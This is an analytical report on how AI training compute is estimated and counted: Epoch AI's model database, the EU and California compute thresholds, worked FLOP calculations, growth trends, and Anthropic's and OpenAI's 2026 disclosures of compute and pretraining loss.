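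Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training couldn't keep growing so quickly without adding much to the total. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and each further increase then takes a lot of compute. The prediction seems to have been right, since the current estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is twice the top of the hardware range for GPT-4.5.

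### Composer 2.5

The clearest published split comes from a smaller developer, Cursor, whose product page *Composer* attributes 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. The rest went into the base model. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart assigns 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of the total. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

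6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor's own part was about 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the chart measures chip time instead of operations, Cursor's part could be as low as 8 × 10²⁴. Either way, a company that hadn't pretrained a large model of its own was using about as much compute for additional training as OpenAI used for the whole of GPT-4, or at least a large fraction of it. (The 85% includes continued pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.)

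Few organisations can afford this. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares post-training now with pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was coming to require more resources than many researchers had.

### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally include in this total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changes its parameters.

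The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that starts from existing weights should also add the compute used to train those weights.

The Commission excludes several other items:

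- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- experiments that contribute only through what researchers learn from them
- the training of a parent model used for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of activations to save memory

The distillation rule covers only the parent's training, so the compute the parent uses to generate private data for the new model still counts. The compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning isn't on either list, but it almost certainly counts under the general rule because those attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. The same argument applies to the compute for running, rather than training, a scoring model.

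Developers can use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The Commission describes two methods, the hardware formula and a count of operations, and it treats all number formats equally. With a 30% margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Imputation from benchmark scores has an average error of 2.2 times, which is far too large to meet this standard.

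According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Cursor's percentages refer to operations, its additional training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times as much compute as training the base model did, far above that threshold.

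California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so it leaves more to interpretation than the Commission's rules do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer has said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models would fall below California's threshold, and Anthropic has called for a lower one.

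Neither threshold covers the compute a model uses when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: using more compute to answer questions, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. The Commission's rule on existing weights should cover much of the compute in the last three cases, but not the extra compute used for answering.

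### A calculation by stage

Chen and colleagues applied the Commission's hardware formula to Thomson-1.0-Large, Thomson Reuters' model for legal, tax and news work. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 17 billion active parameters, and ran every stage on Nvidia's B200 chips, which have a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
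| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Scoring for stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Scoring for stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

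Reinforcement learning and its scoring account for 44% of the total, with scoring alone about 6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model took far less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The utilisation figures look too high. Chen and colleagues estimated them from measurements on a smaller model, but 85% is more than twice the 39% that DeepSeek achieved for V3, and four times EngGPT2's 21%. They may have measured how much of the time the chips were busy, rather than how close the chips came to peak speed. The Commission's formula specifies only the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which could mean either. At a uniform 30% utilisation, the total would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the published figure, so the choice of utilisation figure alone changes the total by far more than the permitted 30% error.

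Counting operations would help settle the question. For a model with 17 billion active parameters, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of continued pretraining corresponds to about 2.5 trillion tokens, while 30% utilisation would correspond to less than 0.9 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues mention the operation count as a cross-check but don't give a result.

A larger problem is that the total leaves out Qwen3.5's own training, which the Commission's rule on existing weights appears to require. If Alibaba trained the base on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3-8B, that would add

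6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and bring the total to 4.1 × 10²⁴, nine times the published figure. The conclusion would still hold, because the base would have needed about 94 trillion tokens to push the total over 10²⁵. On the same assumption, Thomson Reuters' additional training was about an eighth of the base's compute, which is well under the one-third limit for modified models.

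### One model, several totals

For a model closer to the threshold, the counting rules can determine whether it crosses. In an invented example, a developer pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are synthetic, the best fifth of five trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 200 billion active parameters. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates four trillion tokens and trains on three trillion of them, and a scoring model with 20 billion parameters processes all four trillion.

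| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Running total | EU treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 50 billion × 25 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Counted |
| Training on attempts | 6 × 50 billion × 3 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Counted |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 50 billion × 4 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | Almost certainly counted |
| Scoring attempts | 2 × 20 billion × 4 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Probably counted |
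| Synthetic text kept | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Counted if private |
| Synthetic text discarded | 2 × 200 billion × 4 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Counted if private |
| Training the larger model | 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | Not counted |

Every row describes the same model, but the highest total is more than six times the lowest. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold only because it includes the compute for generating text that the developer discarded. If the developer published its synthetic data, the compute for generating it would no longer count, and the total would drop to 9.0 × 10²⁴ even though the model hadn't changed. Even the highest total is less than half of California's threshold.

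Suppose another company had pretrained the model on the first 20 trillion tokens and released the weights, and this developer did everything else. A calculation like the one for Thomson, which covers only the developer's own work, would give 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cumulative total would still be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's own work would equal 83% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the original model, so the Commission would treat the developer as the provider of a new model. That model would be above the threshold for systemic risk.

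## What Epoch AI's database contains and what it shows

Epoch AI first collected its database for a 2022 report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and has kept adding to it. When Epoch AI opened a public page for its data in June 2024, the main dataset covered just over 800 notable models. That dataset now covers about 1,100, and the full database covers more than 3,700.

### How a model gets in

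A model qualifies for the database if it learns from data, someone has trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets out these rules. They exclude an early theory of machine learning that was historically important but never became a working system, and include the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that learned.

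Epoch AI's staff look for new models in the news, in announcements from the main AI companies and in benchmark results. A program also searches Google every week for releases. Staff try to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. Only 215 models in the database date from before 2010, and most of those come from textbooks and reviews.

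Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, counts 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. The database gives the number of chips for 23% of the models, the training time for 15% and the utilisation for 2%, so readers can seldom redo a hardware estimate from the record alone.

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, is one of the better-documented entries. Meta disclosed that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI records 8.1 × 10²³, about halfway between the two. The recorded utilisation of 41.9% is the recorded compute divided by what the chips could have done at full speed, so it isn't a separate measurement.

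### Notable, large-scale and frontier models

Epoch AI sorts the models into overlapping groups.

| Group | Rule | Records |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the basic conditions above | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one test of importance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Used more than 10²³ FLOP | up to 521 |
| Frontier | Ranked among the largest by compute when released | 138 |

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised test, or comparable historical importance. A model also counts if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models at their discretion. The group is therefore very mixed, and includes a weather model with a modest budget as well as the largest language models.

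The citation rule has become stricter. Epoch AI's main data page still gives an older threshold of 1,000 citations.

The threshold for large-scale models is fixed at 10²³ FLOP, so passing it becomes less exceptional each year. GPT-3 used about three times that much compute in 2020, and the highest estimate today is 9,400 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed it by May 2025. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate.

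Epoch AI's pages give two definitions of a frontier model. The main data page and *Data on AI Models* (2025), an overview of the documentation, define it as one of the top 10 models by training compute at the time of its release. An older copy of the main page used the top 5, and the guide to the fields still does. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says only that the rule was "clarified" in May 2025, so it isn't clear which rule produced the 138 models in the table. A top-10 group includes smaller models, so its trend line will sit lower than one for the top 5, even if both rise at the same rate.

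### What the confidence labels mean

In June 2024 Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals. If the labels are accurate, the true value lies inside the stated range nine times out of ten. The table shows the range each label implies for an entry of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | Possible error | Range | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 85% |
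| Likely | 10 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 69% |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a "Confident" estimate is twice the EU's threshold, there is still about a one in seven chance that the model's training compute is below the threshold. A "Speculative" entry with the same estimate could have used less compute than Llama 3 8B or more than Grok 3.

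The confidence label depends on the evidence. Our World in Data quotes Epoch AI's example of a "Confident" estimate, in which a company discloses a training run of 45 days on 30,000 H100s. At the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, the run would take 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range well within a factor of three. An estimate is "Likely" if the method is sound but the inputs are weaker, such as a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre. "Speculative" estimates are best guesses, based for instance on models with similar abilities.

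These descriptions leave room for judgement. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, although the figure comes from a detailed leak and so seems to fit the description of "Likely".

A confidence label can also be based on a model's parameters or data alone. Epoch AI has labelled 3,535 models, and more than 2,100 of them have no compute figure. Counting the "Confident" labels would therefore greatly exaggerate how much is known about training compute.

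### GPT-6 Astra and the other largest entries

The highest figure in the database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data announced the figure in December without a method or a confidence label.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-6 Astra's parameter count, as Artificial Analysis notes, so nobody outside the company can count its training operations without a leak. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI did say that the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

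The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the training as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) refers at one point to 100,000 server racks, but this must be a misreading of a post by Nvidia's chief executive, because each of those racks holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 of them would hold 7.2 million.

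This is enough to check whether the estimate is plausible. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would deliver

100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s,

and would reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 121 days. At 50% utilisation it would take 97 days, and at 30% it would take 161. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI took 100 days as the typical length of a leading run, based on GPT-4 and Grok 3. The Astra figure is therefore about what a hardware estimate with ordinary assumptions would give, and Epoch AI probably reached it that way.

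Astra's data cutoff and release date are weak evidence of how long its training run lasted. Artificial Analysis gives April 2026 as the end of the model's training data, about four months before its release. If OpenAI finished collecting data before it started training, a 121-day run would barely have fit between those dates. But developers can add newer data partway through a run, so training may have started earlier.

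If this was a hardware estimate, Epoch AI's rules would label it "Likely" or "Speculative", because the length of the run is a guess. "Likely" would allow a range from 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The chip count gives a narrower range, from 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a month at 30% utilisation to 2.7 × 10²⁷ for nine months at 50%. The total could be higher if OpenAI used many more than 100,000 chips or trained mostly in 8-bit formats. OpenAI also said other models helped supervise Astra's training, and the estimate may not include the compute they used.

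The next table lists some of the other large estimates from Epoch AI, with the main evidence for each. It isn't a full ranking.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's vague statements about its training |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and training time |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which comes from benchmark scores |
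| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens published by Meta |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |

Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of these models whose developer disclosed both its size and how much data it was trained on. The two highest figures in the table are hard to reconcile. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, as xAI indicated, Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 leaves only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. That is less than a tenth of the pretraining compute, although xAI described the reinforcement learning as "at pretraining scale".

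### Growth rates

Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which means it doubles every 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over ten years, 4.3-fold annual growth would multiply compute by about 2 million, and fivefold growth by almost 10 million.

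The two trends differ partly because they cover different models. The notable group includes image models, game-playing systems and academic work that became famous for its ideas, and many of these used little compute. The frontier trend follows a few companies that are competing to train the largest language models, so it will be steeper if those companies increase their compute faster than everyone else.

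The growth rate also depends on the start date. Suppose the training compute of a single group of models grew 3.9-fold a year from 2010 to 2020 and fivefold a year from 2020 to 2026. Its average growth over the 16 years would be 4.3-fold a year, so both published rates could be right even if they described the same models.

But the two rates may not really differ. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the frontier rate, which includes 4.3. It used a third rate, 4.6, in its 2025 projections.

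The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included and how the trend is fitted. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI took the ten largest models in each region at any given time, kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, and dropped the requirement that they be notable. It then fitted two straight lines to each group, estimating from the data where the first should end and the second begin. A rate from this method isn't directly comparable with the 4.3-fold figure.

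### The missing models

About half of the 1,102 notable models that Our World in Data counted in December 2026 have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The count differs from the 1,128 in the guide to the fields, probably because Our World in Data processes the data before publishing it.

Missing compute figures have been a growing problem for years. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44. The annual number of notable models with a known figure has fallen slightly since 2021, although it had grown by an average of 18% a year since 2010. Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly due to missing data, because leading developers publish fewer details and small models take time to become notable, but it says there may also have been a real decline.

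These two causes distort the recent trend in opposite directions. A small model released this year has had little time to collect 5,000 citations or a million users, so it is probably missing from the notable group, which makes recent models look larger on average than they are. The largest models qualify at once because of their cost or performance. But if their developers disclose too little for Epoch AI to estimate their training compute, they are missing from any trend in compute, which makes recent models look smaller on average than they are.

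The second effect is more serious than the first for the frontier group. Epoch AI needs a compute figure to rank a model, so it has to leave out a leading model that has none and include a smaller model instead.

Missing compute figures also make forecasts hard to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Counting the database entries above that level would now give only a minimum, because some models without a compute figure may also exceed it.

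Missing estimates may also affect which companies appear at the top of the list. The seven highest figures are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be absent because its models used less compute, or because Epoch AI has no estimate for the largest of them.

### How much one wrong estimate can matter

With so few recent figures, a single bad estimate can change the apparent growth rate. Suppose compute really grows fivefold a year and the data contains one model for each year, all correct except the last. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. If the last estimate is wrong by e orders of magnitude, a fit over T years is wrong by

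6e / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

orders of magnitude per year. A tenfold error means that e is 1. Over three years the fit is then off by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2. Over ten years it is off by 0.045, or a factor of 1.11.

| Period | Growth if the last figure is ten times too low | True growth | Growth if it is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
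| 10 years | 4.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 5.6-fold a year |

The ten-year trend barely moves. Over three years, the same mistake could make steady growth look like a sharp slowdown or an explosion.

More data helps if the errors are independent. With five models a year and only one of the latest five estimates wrong, the three-year result would be between 4.4-fold and 5.7-fold. But if all five estimates came from benchmark scores and were too high by the same factor, the result would be as far off as with one model.

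GPT-6 Astra shows how much the recent trend depends on individual estimates. The table compares it directly with earlier models, without fitting a line.

| Earlier model | Its estimate (FLOP) | Years before Astra | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 | 3.0-fold |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 5.9-fold |
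| GPT-4.5, from hardware | 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold |

If the benchmark estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right, OpenAI has been increasing its compute faster than the long-run trend, but if the hardware estimate for the same training run is right, its growth has been well below the trend.

The highest estimate only doubled between February 2025, when Grok 3 was released, and September 2026. At fivefold growth a year, it would have become about twelve times larger, reaching 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 3 may have been unusually large for its time, and the database may be missing a model larger than Astra, since the biggest data centres could have trained one.

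Still, growth in training compute may really have slowed. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run used a constant share of those chips and its length kept growing 1.4-fold a year, its compute would grow only 3.5-fold a year. To keep up fivefold growth, developers would have to give their largest runs a growing share of the available chips or get more computation out of each chip, which they can do only for a while.

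### Who reuses the data

Epoch AI lets anyone copy and republish the database for free if they give credit. Our World in Data uses it for its charts of training compute. Epoch AI says that the UK government and the Stanford AI Index, a widely read annual report on AI, also cite its research.

When the same figure appears in several of these places, it usually comes from Epoch AI each time, so the repetition doesn't confirm it, and any mistake in the original will appear in every copy. The 4.3-fold growth rate isn't independent confirmation of the fivefold one either, since both come from the same collection of models.

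The copies can also disagree because they date from different times. Our World in Data retrieved its data on 26 November 2026 and plans its next update for January 2027, so a correction that Epoch AI makes in December won't appear in those charts for several weeks. Epoch AI's own pages also date from different times. Its summary for outside readers still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the estimate for Grok 4 is only a little over half the estimate for Astra.

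## How outside estimates compare with what companies disclose

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper lists, in an appendix, the training compute of every model in the GPT-3 family and of several rival models from Google and Facebook. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no compute figure. Meta and DeepSeek kept publishing enough about their open models for anyone to calculate the training compute, but outsiders could not check their estimates for leading closed models against the true numbers. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which made a partial check possible.

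### Why companies keep the figure secret

Companies usually withhold compute figures for competitive reasons. Rivals could compare a model's training compute with its test scores to see how efficiently the company trains, and so judge how far ahead or behind they are. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that disclosure hurts a company competitively but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar concession in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) when the company published its models' pretraining loss in November.

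Even an auditor with inside access can publish only part of what it sees. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, non-public evidence about its own research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

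In December 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argued that the law should require companies to publish training compute. They point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Other kinds of disclosure, such as reports of security incidents, may need new systems, but companies already have their compute figures, and Ritchie says they could publish them by the end of the day.

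A reader of Ritchie's newsletter objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways. This is a problem because the choice of what to include can change a model's total severalfold. A disclosure law would therefore need counting rules, like those the European Commission has written for its threshold. A legal requirement would also weaken the objection that disclosure helps competitors, since companies would all learn about each other at the same time, although the most efficient company would still give away more useful information than it gained.

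### What Anthropic said

McCandlish and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the announcement on 4 December. They introduced the 6ND rule in 2020, before they co-founded Anthropic.

McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan repeats the claim in an essay, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports that Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less". backslashN adds that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

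It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, says Kaplan lists synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning among the things that still need a great deal of compute. If Anthropic left that compute out, some models could be below 10²⁶ FLOP by the company's count but above it by the Commission's.

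Anthropic didn't name the models that used more. Its 2026 releases range from small models such as Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, which has the largest base of the four models that Kaplan compares, so "most" could leave out all the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs on LessWrong, made this point in a reply to backslashN, who had taken the claim to be about frontier models. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less, and possibly Opus 5 as well.

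Some other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview, released in April, is an exception. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's unusually large jump in capability, gives more training compute as a likely cause. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but better methods and a larger training run could both have contributed.

McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate its training compute. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that didn't limit its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

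Anthropic also uses this argument to support a lower legal threshold. The company described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he has no access to the other companies' figures. If he is right, rivals' models of similar ability may already be above 10²⁶ while many Claude models are between the two thresholds.

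### An estimate made before the announcement

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained Claude Opus 4.x (versions 4 to 4.8) with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the announcement, he explained which of his assumptions he would change.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
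| Chip utilisation when serving users | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Size of the training cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The 6ND rule turns these assumptions into totals. At 120 tokens per parameter, the earlier guess implies 78 trillion training tokens:

6 × 650 × 10⁹ × 78 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The revised guess implies 27 trillion:

6 × 450 × 10⁹ × 27 × 10¹² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Half of this fourfold drop comes from using fewer tokens per parameter, and half from the smaller model. A smaller model reduces compute in two ways, because it needs less compute per token and, at a given ratio of tokens to parameters, fewer tokens.

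An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so 25,000 of them using BF16 have a quarter of the peak speed of 50,000 using FP8. At 40% utilisation, either version of the run would take just under three months. Nesov had assumed FP8 partly because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in that format as in BF16, which gives developers a strong reason to adopt it.

Nesov worked backwards from Anthropic's profit margin on serving its models, because he had no leaked parameter count. The margin indicates roughly what each token costs the company. That cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls as the chips run closer to their peak speed. A model with 650 billion active parameters served at 65% utilisation therefore costs about as much per token as one with 325 billion served at 30%. The profit margin fits either model, but by the 6ND rule the larger one takes four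 times as much compute to train if both have the same number of tokens per parameter. Nesov chose a size in between and made up the rest of the difference by halving the tokens per parameter.

If Opus 4.x is among the models below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov now believes, his original guess was at least three times too high. The error would be larger if Anthropic used considerably less compute than that, or if post-training took up much of the total. Nesov chose his new assumptions to fit the announcement, so the revised guess doesn't independently support it. Other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well, including a model of the original size trained on far fewer tokens.

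Nesov's estimates for other models now depend on the same information. He had expected Anthropic to pretrain a 2027 model with about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8. He now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16, for a run the company has postponed to January. He also considers the possibility that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it did, and if newer methods have made training three times as efficient, an equally good model would now need only 10²⁶ FLOP.

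### Epoch AI's figures for Claude

Epoch AI's estimates for Claude cover only models from 2024 and 2025, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement covers only 2026, so readers can't use it to check any of those estimates directly.

The announcement casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic built the Opus 4 versions it released in 2026 on the original Opus 4 base, their totals should include the compute used to train that base. A total below 10²⁶ FLOP for any of those versions would then mean that Epoch AI's estimate was at least 1.5 times the true value. If Anthropic instead pretrained a new base with better methods, the estimate could still be right.

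### Why loss can't simply be converted into compute

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Loss falls as training compute rises, so it might seem possible to estimate the undisclosed compute figures from these curves. The table gives some of the published values.

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
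| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
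| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Taken at face value, the figures would imply that Claude 1, from 2023, is far better than OpenAI's strongest model of 2026. Faisal reports that Kaplan says only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared.

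The way a model splits text into tokens also affects its loss. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens, another splits it into 225, and both predict the whole passage equally well, the second model's average loss per token will be 11% higher because its tokens contain more text on average. The actual difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is only about 3%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

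Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the companies. That would make their models' losses easier to compare, but converting those losses into compute would still require the constants in the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, which OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss. One of those constants is the floor c, and Pachocki himself says that not knowing the floor makes it difficult to use loss to set limits.

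The compute estimate depends heavily on the floor. If the exponent b is −0.1 and OpenAI's methods never changed, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would require roughly 5.6 times as much compute with a floor of zero, 15 times with a floor of 0.3, and 79 times with a floor of 0.5.

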